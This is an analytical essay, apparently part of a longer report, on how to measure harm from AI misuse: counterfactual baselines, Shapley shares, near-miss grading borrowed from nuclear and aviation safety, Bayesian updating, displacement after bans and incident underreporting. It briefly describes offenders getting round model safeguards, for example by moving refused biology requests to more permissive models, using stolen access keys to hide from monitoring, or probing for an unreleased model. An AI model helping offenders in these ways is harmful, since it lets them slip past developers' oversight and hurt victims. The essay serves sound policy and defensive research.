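Measuring the difference one model made works badly when offenders have several to choose from. The gang in the earlier example steals $20,000 a month by hand and $80,000 with a chatbot, a difference of $720,000 over a year. Suppose five developers offer equally good chatbots and the gang can switch freely between them. If only one developer blocks the gang, it moves to another chatbot and steals as much as before, so each developer can truthfully claim that its model added nothing. If all five block it, the gang steals $720,000 less over the year. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, because more than one cause would have been enough to produce it.

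One reply is to judge the five developers as a group, since together they made a difference of $720,000. This is the right figure for a law or an industry agreement that would bind all five. A single developer can't decide what to do from this figure alone, because the value of its safeguards depends on what the others do. Suppose each of the other four has an independent 90% chance of blocking the gang. The chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the fifth developer averts about $472,000 on average by blocking it too. If each has only a 50% chance, the figure falls to $45,000. A developer will therefore undervalue its own safeguards if it measures its model against rivals' current models and assumes that those rivals will never improve theirs.

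Another reply is to divide the joint contribution using the Shapley value, a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation. Each chatbot's share is the harm it would add, on average, if the five became available one at a time in random order. The first to become available would add $720,000 and the rest would add nothing. Each has a one-in-five chance of being first, so each developer's share is $144,000, and the shares add up to the whole.

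The method also handles the opposite problem, in which offenders need several models at once. The China-based dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its hired workers, and an image model for profile pictures. If the scheme needed all three, attributing to each developer the difference its model made would count the full harm three times, whereas the Shapley value would assign each developer a third of it.

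Shapley shares work well for dividing a bill, such as payments into a compensation fund, but they can mislead a developer about the effect of its decisions. If a sixth equally good chatbot appears, each share drops from $144,000 to $120,000, although the gang steals as much as before. If instead one of the original five chatbots is better than the rest and lets the gang steal $90,000 a month, its developer's share is $264,000, but blocking the gang would avert only $120,000 because the gang would switch to another chatbot.

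A third reply is to hold part of the baseline fixed. Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs moments before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so under the simple comparison Alice did him no harm. They propose ignoring the effect of Alice's action on Eve and comparing what happened with a world in which neither of them robs Bob, so that Alice did harm him. For the gang, this means holding fixed the fact that it didn't use the other four chatbots. The developer whose chatbot it used is then responsible for the full $720,000 and the others for nothing, which is close to how people ordinarily assign blame.

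This comparison can't be right in every case, however. Richens and colleagues also consider a version in which Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, and they think Eve's plans should count in that case. A developer might similarly argue that its closely monitored model keeps offenders away from an unmonitored one. That defence would be fair if the developer could show that offenders would otherwise have used the unmonitored model and done more harm with it.

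Analysts can also fix the baseline in time, for example by comparing every new model with the tools people had in 2023. This makes it possible to see small increases in risk add up, which a baseline updated with each release would hide. But a fixed baseline is a poor measure of what one developer's filter achieves today, because offenders choose among today's tools. A developer would need the fixed baseline to track how much risk AI has added overall, and a current one to decide which of its safeguards are worth having.

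## The view that an incident matters as a warning

Some people judge an incident more by what it suggests will happen next than by the harm it caused or AI's share of that harm. For them, the chikungunya request that Anthropic blocked may be among the most important cases in its September report, although nobody was infected. They would give less weight to a fraud that cost its victims millions if a developer learned nothing new from it.

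Their main argument is that the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose AI misuse has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance of ten years without one is then 82%, so a developer that waited for victims would probably see a decade of reassuring figures and learn about the danger only when the catastrophe happened. Insurers have the same problem. Lloyd's of London (2017) warned in *Reimagining history* that a lack of recorded losses can give a false picture of a threat if it reflects near misses and good luck.

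Lloyd's gives the example of an Air France flight that terrorists hijacked in Algiers in December 1994, planning to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. An informant had warned the French authorities, and commandos stormed the plane while it was refuelling in Marseille. The hijacking did far less harm than the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it showed, almost seven years before them, that terrorists wanted to fly an airliner into a landmark. It was a precursor, an event that did little harm but was a step towards a much worse one.

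A failed attempt can also show what a model is able to do. If a hacker gets a chatbot to write working malware but lacks the skill to deploy it, a more skilled customer could use the same chatbot and succeed. The next model may also be able to handle the deployment.

### Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score

Anthropic has a scoring system that reflects this view. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, introduced the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, and applied it to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three components:

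- *Threat* (0 to 35 points) covers how clearly the user intends harm, how skilled they are and how they try to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill from the user's prompts and use of tools.
- *Vulnerability* (0 to 35 points) covers how far the model can enable the harm that the user asked for, and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and direct software connections score highest because they can automate actions.
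- *Impact* (0 to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences of AI's part in the operation, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

The average account scored 46.8, and an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100. Because the impact component combines actual and potential consequences, readers can't tell from a high score whether anyone was hurt.

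Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Guru and colleagues add the components instead, so that the score is still meaningful when one is absent or unclear. In one of their examples, a clearly malicious user gets Claude to produce working malware, but there is no evidence that anyone has deployed it.

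The table works through that example with invented points. The last column divides each component by its maximum, multiplies the results and scales the product to 100.

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished malware, no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Minor hacker with one victim | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6 |
| The same malware after a victim comes to light | 28 | 28 | 15 | 71 | 32 |

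Addition ranks the malware author above the minor hacker from the start, while multiplication does so only after somebody gets hurt. This makes addition more useful to an investigator deciding which account to look at next.

The zero comes from treating "no known victim" as "no chance of a victim", not from multiplication itself. If the analyst thought there was a 10% chance that someone would deploy the malware and cause 15 points of impact, the expected impact would be 1.5 points and the product about 3. That product would be a better guide to expected harm than the sum, but the analyst would need some basis for the 10%. Addition avoids this problem because it doesn't involve estimating the chance of harm.

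Guru and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful" but measures of how concerning a case is. An account can score 70 with no points for impact, and a score of 80 doesn't imply twice the expected harm of a score of 40. The ranking seems fairly stable, since leaving out technical skill kept the top six accounts in the same order and barely changed the rest. But a stable ranking can still be inaccurate. Testing whether high scores predict serious harm would require checking whether high-scoring users go on to do more damage than low-scoring ones, and a developer usually can't see what users do after it bans them.

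### How the nuclear industry grades near misses

Other industries try to estimate how close an event came to disaster, which ARiES leaves out. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to study accident precursors in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

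NRC analysts work out the probability that an event would have led to core damage:

conditional core damage probability = P(core damage | the event that occurred)

They start with a risk model of the particular plant, enter the equipment that failed, and calculate the chance that enough of the remaining pumps, generators and human responses would have failed too. If inspectors find broken equipment before anything has gone wrong, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it was out of service. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives these cut-offs:

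- *Precursor*: a probability of at least one in a million, with a higher bar for some reactor shutdowns.
- *Important precursor*: at least one in 10,000.
- *Significant precursor*: at least one in 1,000. The NRC reports these to Congress.

In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling. The operators cooled the reactor by other means. The NRC puts the probability of core damage at 40%, compared with 0.6% for the cracks and other defects found at Davis-Besse in 2002. Neither event damaged a core, so a ranking by core damage would treat them as equal.

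An AI version would need a similar model of the obstacles between the offender and a severe outcome. Suppose a hacker uses a chatbot to get into a water company's office network, and a ban stops the attack there. An analyst might estimate a 10% chance that the hacker would otherwise have reached the treatment controls, a 20% chance of then being able to operate them, and a 25% chance that the safety cut-offs would have failed. The probability of contaminated water is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.5%, which is five times the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor.

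Nobody has decades of failure records for these steps. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about one in 5,400 to one in seven. In the nearest existing work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine security experts estimated how AI changes the parts of an attack scenario, once before a discussion and once after. Their estimates varied especially widely for quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

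Hackers also differ from pumps in that they learn from failure and look for the weakest barrier. A model that treated each step as an independent accident would probably underestimate the danger from a determined group.

The NRC also works from a more complete set of events than readers of misuse reports do. American plants must report certain kinds of events, and reviewers discard about 85% of the reports in an initial screening.

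### How airlines and insurers do it

Airlines have a simpler method, event risk classification. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the UN's aviation agency, has analysts answer two questions about an event:

1. If it had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
2. How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

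Suppose a plane bursts its tyres and stops just before the end of the runway. In the worst case everyone would have died, but the most credible accident might be a slow overrun with a few injuries. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* contains a similar rule from EU law. Analysts choose the most likely type of accident, then estimate the potential loss of life from the aircraft's size and how close it was to populated areas.

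In the ICAO version, the two answers determine a cell in a grid of values from 1 to 2,500. The values rise exponentially, so one serious near miss can outweigh hundreds of trivial events. An airline can add up the values for its events to see whether its risk is growing. ICAO notes that the method wasn't designed for other industries and that users first need a model of the barriers in their own field.

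For AI misuse, the barriers would include a model's refusals, the developer's monitoring, a bank's checks and the victim's own defences. In the Central African radio case, the most credible outcome was that security forces would detain or kill some of the people the operator wanted to name as militants. Claude's refusal was one barrier, but it isn't clear what other protection those people had, so the incident would still rate highly. The 70 French-run news sites would rate much lower, because the most credible outcome was that misleading articles would reach a modest audience.

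Insurers have a looser method, called downward counterfactual analysis. Lloyd's and the modelling company RMS recommend asking how an event could have gone worse, in addition to the usual question of how it could have gone better. In July 2017 an Air Canada pilot approaching San Francisco mistook a taxiway for the runway while four fully loaded planes were waiting on it. Air traffic control ordered the pilot to abort the landing, and the plane came within 30 metres of the ground before it climbed. If the pilot had pulled up five seconds later, it would have hit one of the waiting planes. The insured loss was roughly zero, but the event showed that a single mistake could endanger more than 500 passengers.

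*Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* attributes the neglect of such questions partly to outcome bias, the habit of giving special weight to what actually happened. Insurance News suggests that a 2014 apartment fire in Melbourne, which spread through flammable cladding, might have been a missed warning of the deadly Grenfell Tower fire in London three years later.

An analyst could treat an AI incident in the same way by changing one detail at a time. The French-speaking hacker who broke into at least 14 organisations could have deleted their files as well as copying them, or Anthropic could have found the account a month later. Each variation needs a probability and an estimate of the harm, or the exercise produces only a list of frightening scenarios. The analyst also needs to know why the real operation went no further, which developers often can't see.

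### Incidents as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much an incident should change anyone's mind:

odds after the incident = odds before × P(incident if the worry is true) / P(incident if the worry is false)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a criminal group is preparing to use its model against hospitals. The developer then finds an account that has been mapping a hospital's network. It expects to find such an account 40% of the time if the group is preparing an attack and 5% of the time if not, so the discovery multiplies the odds by eight. The odds become 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or about 47%. Nobody has been harmed, but the developer now has good reason to warn hospitals and look for related accounts.

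An alarming incident is weak evidence if it would probably have turned up anyway, so the result depends heavily on the 5%. If security students often map hospital networks for practice, the developer might find such an account 20% of the time even if no group is planning anything. The discovery is then only twice as likely if the worry is true as if it is false, and the probability rises to just 18%.

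Analysts also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a newspaper reports the developer's discovery and someone treats the article as a second, independent discovery, the probability rises from 47% to 88% with no new information.

A failed operation can be a reason to worry less. Suppose an analyst thinks a new propaganda method has a 10% chance of working, and expects an operation using it to fail 60% of the time if the method works and 95% of the time if it doesn't. One failure lowers the probability that the method works to about 7%. But the failure may also show that the operators are keen to keep trying, so the analyst should estimate separately whether they will try again and whether they will succeed.

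### The campaign against American data centres

The data-centre posts that OpenAI treated as a warning in June 2026 are a useful test case. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) traces them to ChatGPT users who probably did social media work for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The users posed as ordinary Americans and posted comments and images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, which help set the price of electricity supply, and posted their material alongside links to real news stories. They also uploaded a report containing a plan for Facebook that included believable everyday personas, paid advertising and backup accounts.

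OpenAI saw no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. It still called the campaign significant because it showed Chinese operators testing arguments against the infrastructure that AI depends on, "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion".

The campaign is reasonable evidence that some people working for Chinese government clients wanted to inflame this debate, and the Facebook plan suggests that they meant to continue. It is weaker evidence of a deliberate effort to slow American AI. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: ‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* reports that state-backed groups readily attach themselves to genuine domestic movements when doing so helps them destabilise a country. A contractor hired to stir up American arguments might well have chosen data centres simply because many Americans were already angry about them.

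Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre built near them. By May 2026, 21% were in favour and 71% against. Masley argues that there is only weak evidence that Chinese accounts posting during this period caused the swing, though someone who knew only the timing might credit them with it. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that the debate "existed already" and that he saw no signs the operation had succeeded.

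A partial test of OpenAI's warning came in August, when X announced that it had found a farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported that 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy. Walker (2026) covered the same announcement under a far more dramatic headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, although the article's summary said opposition was already widespread. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) later reported that a Clemson University researcher had found no engagement with most of the accounts.

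X's discovery supports OpenAI's view that Chinese operators were interested in the subject, but it adds little if the accounts belonged to the network OpenAI had already found. The lack of engagement is further evidence that the method wasn't working.

### Imagined catastrophes and interested developers

Critics of this view object that anyone can turn any incident into a catastrophe by imagining enough steps. For the data-centre campaign to damage American AI, five things would have had to happen: the fake accounts gained real followers, those followers shared the posts, readers changed their minds, local officials blocked projects as a result, and developers failed to build elsewhere. If each step had a 20% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about one in 3,000. In San Francisco, by contrast, a five-second delay would have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

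The objection is therefore a good reason to estimate each step, but not to ignore near misses. Asking for the most credible accident, as airlines do, rules out many far-fetched scenarios, and setting a minimum probability rules out others. Developers could also make their warnings testable. In June OpenAI could have predicted that a Chinese campaign against data centres would reach Category Three on the Breakout Scale within a year. If none did, readers would have reason to give OpenAI's next similar warning less weight.

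These checks work less well for unprecedented catastrophes, where a strict cut-off might exclude the one warning that mattered. But a developer could set a lower cut-off for an engineered virus than for a propaganda campaign, just as the NRC examines one-in-a-million chances of core damage because the outcome would be so bad.

Another objection is that developers may benefit from alarming accounts. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI has sought large sums to build data centres, so it is not neutral in a debate about them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) notes that the company's claims echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. A report that links opponents of data centres with Chinese propaganda could discredit people with sincere complaints about their electricity bills.

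OpenAI's interest doesn't make its findings false. It published the evidence that the campaign had flopped, which it probably wouldn't have stressed if its only aim had been to cause alarm. But a developer with a stake in the subject is more likely to look for such a campaign and publish what it finds, whether or not the wider threat is real. This brings the two probabilities in Bayes' rule closer together, so the discovery should change readers' minds less than if a disinterested party had made it. Readers have more reason to trust OpenAI's account of what the users did than its judgement that the campaign was significant.

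The NRC deals with this problem by separating the people who grade events from the companies involved. A plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis but doesn't write it, and the Commission has told its staff to keep the work independent of licensing decisions. The NRC also publishes detailed analyses of events that turned out to fall below the cut-off. In the cases described here, OpenAI and Anthropic graded incidents involving their own models. An arrangement like the NRC's would require them to give outside analysts access to the underlying chat logs.

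## What the offender would have done without the model

People who hold the three views disagree first about the baseline. Someone who judges an incident by the harm it did doesn't need one, because the victims have lost their money whatever else the thieves might have used. Someone who judges it by what AI added can't estimate the added harm without one. Someone who reads it as a warning wants to know whether the offender could do the same thing next year with a model that nobody can switch off.

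### Five baselines for one gang

The gang in the earlier example steals $80,000 a month with a chatbot or $20,000 a month by hand. If the chatbot's developer never notices, the gang steals $960,000 in a year. The table gives invented figures for what it would have stolen with each alternative.

| What the gang would have used instead | Takings over the year | Harm attributable to the model |
|---|---|---|
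| No AI | $240,000 | $720,000 |
| AI models of 2023 | $420,000 | $540,000 |
| The best open-weight model | $780,000 | $180,000 |
| A rival's closed model | $900,000 | $60,000 |
| The same model through a new account, after three days | $952,000 | $8,000 |

The thefts are the same in every row, but the attributable harm shrinks by a factor of 90.

Each baseline suits a different question. Comparing with no AI shows how AI as a whole has affected fraud, and comparing with the tools available in a fixed past year, as some company policies do, shows what progress since then has added. The best open-weight model sets a minimum for what the gang can do, because nobody can withdraw it. A rival's model is the relevant baseline for a developer deciding whether to block the gang unilaterally, but if several developers use this baseline, each can point to the others and claim to have added no harm.

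The new account is an odd baseline because the gang is still using the same model. The $8,000 measures how much a ban achieves, not how much the model helps. A developer using this baseline could call its model harmless just because its bans are ineffective.

Nobody knows which alternative a gang would have chosen, so an estimate should weight each one by its probability. If there is a 30% chance that the gang would have worked without AI, a 50% chance that it would have used an open-weight model and a 20% chance that it would have used a rival company's model, its expected takings without the original model are $642,000 and the attributable harm is $318,000. The weights matter more than anything else in this calculation, and the best evidence for them comes from displacement, the movement of blocked offenders to another tool, account, method or target.

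### What people did after a developer blocked them

The clearest case of displacement in Anthropic's September report is the virology platform behind the chikungunya request. Its operator returned within days of the May 2026 ban, and the platform then used other companies' more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would have refused. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results.

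The block therefore moved the most sensitive requests to other models but apparently didn't stop the project. How much harm it averted depends on how much worse those models are at virology, which Anthropic doesn't estimate. The operator kept coming back to Claude for other work, which suggests that the substitutes were worse at some tasks.

In the Mali case, the harm attributable to Claude differs from the harm the ban averted. The consultant used Claude as the "primary engineering workforce", in Anthropic's words, for the surveillance platform, which can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number without a court order. If the intelligence service would otherwise have needed years to find enough engineers, much of the harm in those years is attributable to Claude. But the ban left the installed platform running, so it could avert only the harm from later improvements. A ban a few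 months earlier might have averted far more.

Other offenders had prepared alternatives or found them quickly. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it said the Chinese technology company Alibaba was using to harvest Claude's answers and train its own models. The traffic soon moved to a second set of accounts.

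Substitutes can be much worse than the model they replace, however. A researcher who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but safeguards on the stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed, and its persistence suggests that it didn't think it could get the same capabilities elsewhere.

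These cases probably make displacement look more common than it is, because investigators notice operators who come back but see no further trace of those who give up after a ban. Anthropic also chose to publish notable cases, which are more likely to involve persistent offenders. OpenAI has found that some offenders use several models at different stages of their work, so they would lose less from any one ban. It doesn't say what share of offenders do this.

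### How close the substitutes are

The gap between open-weight and leading closed models depends on the skill. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder. British and American government institutes had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, models had to exploit flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code, in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

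Those results could have led an analyst in the summer to overestimate how much a closed model added to what a hacker could do, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A hacker therefore had to choose between a stronger model that might refuse and a weaker one that probably wouldn't. For any request that the closed model reliably refuses, the open model is the better tool, even if its test scores are very low.

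The gap also changed quickly. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Its hacking ability had also risen, although Moonshot had not set out to train it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

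Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test in which a model gets a program's source code and a short hint, and has to exploit a recently disclosed flaw. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
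| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

How much good the cuts did depends, again, on the baseline. They doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But a hacker who can download any open model could use DeepSeek's, which solves 85.7% of the tasks on this test, so the cuts lower that hacker's success rate by at most 4.8 percentage points from the uncut model's 90.5%. A hacker who moves from Kimi K3 to the trimmed model still solves more than twice as many tasks. The cuts achieved Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing an open model more capable than those already available, but they did not make the model a weak hacking tool.

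Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The table was based on a closed model earning the gang $15,000 a month more than the best open one for the whole year, or $180,000 in total. If an open model catches up after four months, the extra harm stops at $60,000. A developer that keeps offenders off its model then mostly delays their access to that capability, and the value of the delay depends on how defenders use it.

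### Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

Nobody seems to have measured displacement across AI models, but researchers have measured it in a similar market. DDoS-for-hire services, also called booters, knock websites and home internet connections offline by flooding them with traffic. A subscription costs a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no skill. Police regularly seize the services' web domains. Researchers can then see how the total number of attacks changes, because they run decoy computers around the world that record many of them.

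Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used an interrupted time series, a method for cases in which an intervention affects everyone at once and leaves no control group. They modelled the number of attacks per week from June 2016 to April 2019 roughly as follows:

log(expected attacks) = a + b × week + seasonal effect + δ × (1 during the intervention's effect, otherwise 0)

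The first three terms estimate what would have happened without the intervention, and δ measures the departure from that estimate. The trend term b was 0.010, so attacks were growing by about 1% a week. For an FBI operation in December 2018 that seized 15 domains and arrested three operators, δ was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were 32% below the level the model predicted without the operation.

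*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to two later waves of seizures. The table's first three rows come from Collier and colleagues, and the rest come from Vu and colleagues. The last column multiplies the size of the fall by how long it lasted, as a rough measure of averted harm.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted | Attacks averted, in normal weeks' worth |
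|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Seizure of one large booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Seizure of 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Seizure of 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | About 0 |

Even the most effective of these prevented less than 8% of a year's attacks. The Webstresser seizure also seems to have provoked reprisals. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146% for about four weeks.

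The estimates may still be too high. Collier and colleagues looked for periods in which attacks fell well below the trend and matched them to known events, a method more likely to find interventions that worked than ones that didn't. The December 2022 seizures came just before Christmas, and two of the four datasets Vu and colleagues used also show a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues conclude that the seizures may have caused only part of the measured fall.

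Many booters returned within days of being seized. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one booter seized in December 2018 had a new domain among the million most popular websites three days later, and that customers' old logins still worked. After the December 2022 seizures, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 returned, typically within two days.

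However, the returning services' new domains got 80–90% less traffic than their old ones had. The number of attacks still recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues think that new booters may have taken over the market, or that customers moved to other services or methods. Someone who looked only at the seized services' traffic would see a large and lasting fall and miss the recovery elsewhere, and so would an AI developer that measured a ban's success by the activity of the banned customers.

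Displacement was far from complete, though. In the first wave, 23 of the 48 booters never returned, and a few operators tried to sell their code or looked for other work. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study of a large booter that lost its PayPal accounts. Only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The operators who came back after the first wave were probably more committed, which would help explain why the second wave removed nobody.

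Warnings may displace fewer people than seizures do. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on Britain started to rise again soon after the campaign ended. The comparison with the United States makes this better evidence than most of the seizures provide.

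Beyond booters, Vu and colleagues cite similar recoveries after action against phishing sites, networks of infected computers and criminal marketplaces. The ransomware group LockBit resurfaced a week after a coordinated police operation. Traditional policing also displaces offenders, who look for new sellers or places when police close an established market.

These results apply only partly to AI. Booter customers are often teenagers with a grudge about a computer game. A casual scammer might give up after a ban as readily as many of them did, but a state contractor with a monthly quota probably wouldn't. AI users can also switch more easily, because rival chatbots are legal and openly advertised. But a blocked hacker may have to settle for a noticeably weaker model, whereas one booter is about as good as another.

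With partial displacement, banning the gang still averts some harm, but much less than the developer might claim. In the first example, the ban after three months averted $540,000 only because the gang went back to writing its own messages. If the gang instead loses two weeks and then earns $65,000 a month with an open-weight model, the ban averts $167,500, less than a third as much.

### When a monitored model reduces harm

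All five baselines in the gang's table assume that the model adds to the harm or leaves it unchanged. But a gang using a closely monitored model could do less harm than it would have done without AI, because the developer may catch it. Discussions of uplift usually overlook this possibility. Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it for what. Nobody can monitor a gang this way if it works by telephone or runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

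Suppose the developer spots the gang after two months and gives the chat logs to the police, who arrest everyone involved. By then the gang has stolen $160,000. By hand it would have stolen $240,000 over the year, so the attributable harm is minus $80,000.

More generally, suppose an offender does h dollars of harm a month without AI and has a chance p of being stopped for good in any month. The expected total is h/p. If a model multiplies the monthly harm by k and raises the monthly chance of being stopped to q, the total becomes kh/q. The model therefore reduces harm only if

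q > k × p

The chatbot quadruples the gang's monthly takings, so the gang steals less in total only if its monthly chance of being stopped more than quadruples. If the police have a 5% chance each month of stopping a gang that works by hand, it steals an average of $400,000 before they stop it. With the chatbot, the average is $320,000 if the monthly chance rises to 25%, but $800,000 if it rises only to 10%.

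A ban alone can't produce this result. A gang that loses its account and goes back to working by hand has still stolen more than it would have without the chatbot. The result requires something the gang can't undo by switching tools, such as an arrest or a frozen bank account. Anthropic shared intelligence about the virology platform and the Yemeni rocket group with outside partners, but doesn't mention an arrest in either case. In Mali the customer was the state's own intelligence service, so referring the case to local police wasn't an option.

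There is stronger evidence that developers learn things that others don't. Anthropic writes that scientists inadvertently reveal secrets in conversations with Claude, and that AI companies will have a view of real-world threats that governments lack. Anthropic learned more about the virology platform after the operator came back, including that the chikungunya work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

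Strict refusals can therefore cause harm that is easy to miss. If a refusal sends the gang to an open-weight model, where it steals $65,000 a month and the police again have only a 5% chance of stopping it each month, the expected thefts are $1.3 million. Letting it keep using the monitored chatbot would limit them to $320,000, if the 25% monthly chance of arrest is realistic. But the developer would have to let people lose money while it gathered evidence, and few victims would accept that reasoning. The argument for allowing continued use fails for a request to make a virus more transmissible, because a single success could do more harm than any later arrest could prevent.

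## How many incidents go unseen, and what the reported ones represent

People who hold the three views also disagree about how well the published cases represent the rest. Adding up harm requires knowing what share of it goes unreported. People looking for warnings need to know whether alarming cases are rising because the behaviour has become more common or because detection has improved.

A rate needs a numerator (how many incidents of a defined kind occurred) and a denominator (how many accounts, operations or attempts there were in which one could have occurred). Misuse reports give part of the numerator and rarely any denominator. They also suffer from selection, because developers are more likely to find and publish some cases than others. The effect on any share is easy to write down:

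odds among published cases = odds among all cases × selection ratio

The selection ratio is the chance that a developer finds and publishes a case with some feature, divided by the same chance for a case without it.

Suppose 1,000 influence operations use a model in a year and 20 of them, or 2%, reach a real audience. The developer finds 30% of the successful operations and publishes half of those. It finds 10% of the failures and publishes 5% of those. Readers then see three successes and about five failures, so the success rate appears to be 38%. The selection ratio is 30, because a successful operation is 30 times as likely to be published as a failed one.

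Selection can also make operations look less successful than they would have been without intervention. Anthropic often sees influence operations while people are still preparing them, so some of the operations in its September report may have failed because Anthropic banned the operators.

### Which incidents go missing

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six stages. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, keep a record and report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and decide that it belongs there. If 70% of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, the database would contain about 12% of all incidents.

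Reported incidents aren't a random sample of all incidents. News coverage favours sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who complain publicly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) suggests that the AI Incident Database may over-represent misinformation relative to other harms, since people who spread misinformation, unlike spies and thieves, want attention. Companies report few incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

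Databases can also overcount. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so a late follow-up article may appear as a second incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. Its largest block of records comes from one independent research site, and it warns against using its counts to estimate how common incidents are.

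Offenders who worry about monitoring can keep their activity out of a developer's incident count. The French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's September report used stolen access keys for a month, which mixed the hacker's requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Others can run an open-weight model where no developer can observe them. Anthropic found the radio operation in the Central African Republic, one of the widest-reaching in its report, only after a tip from outside researchers. Offenders who go unseen are therefore probably more careful than those who get caught, and some may be more dangerous.

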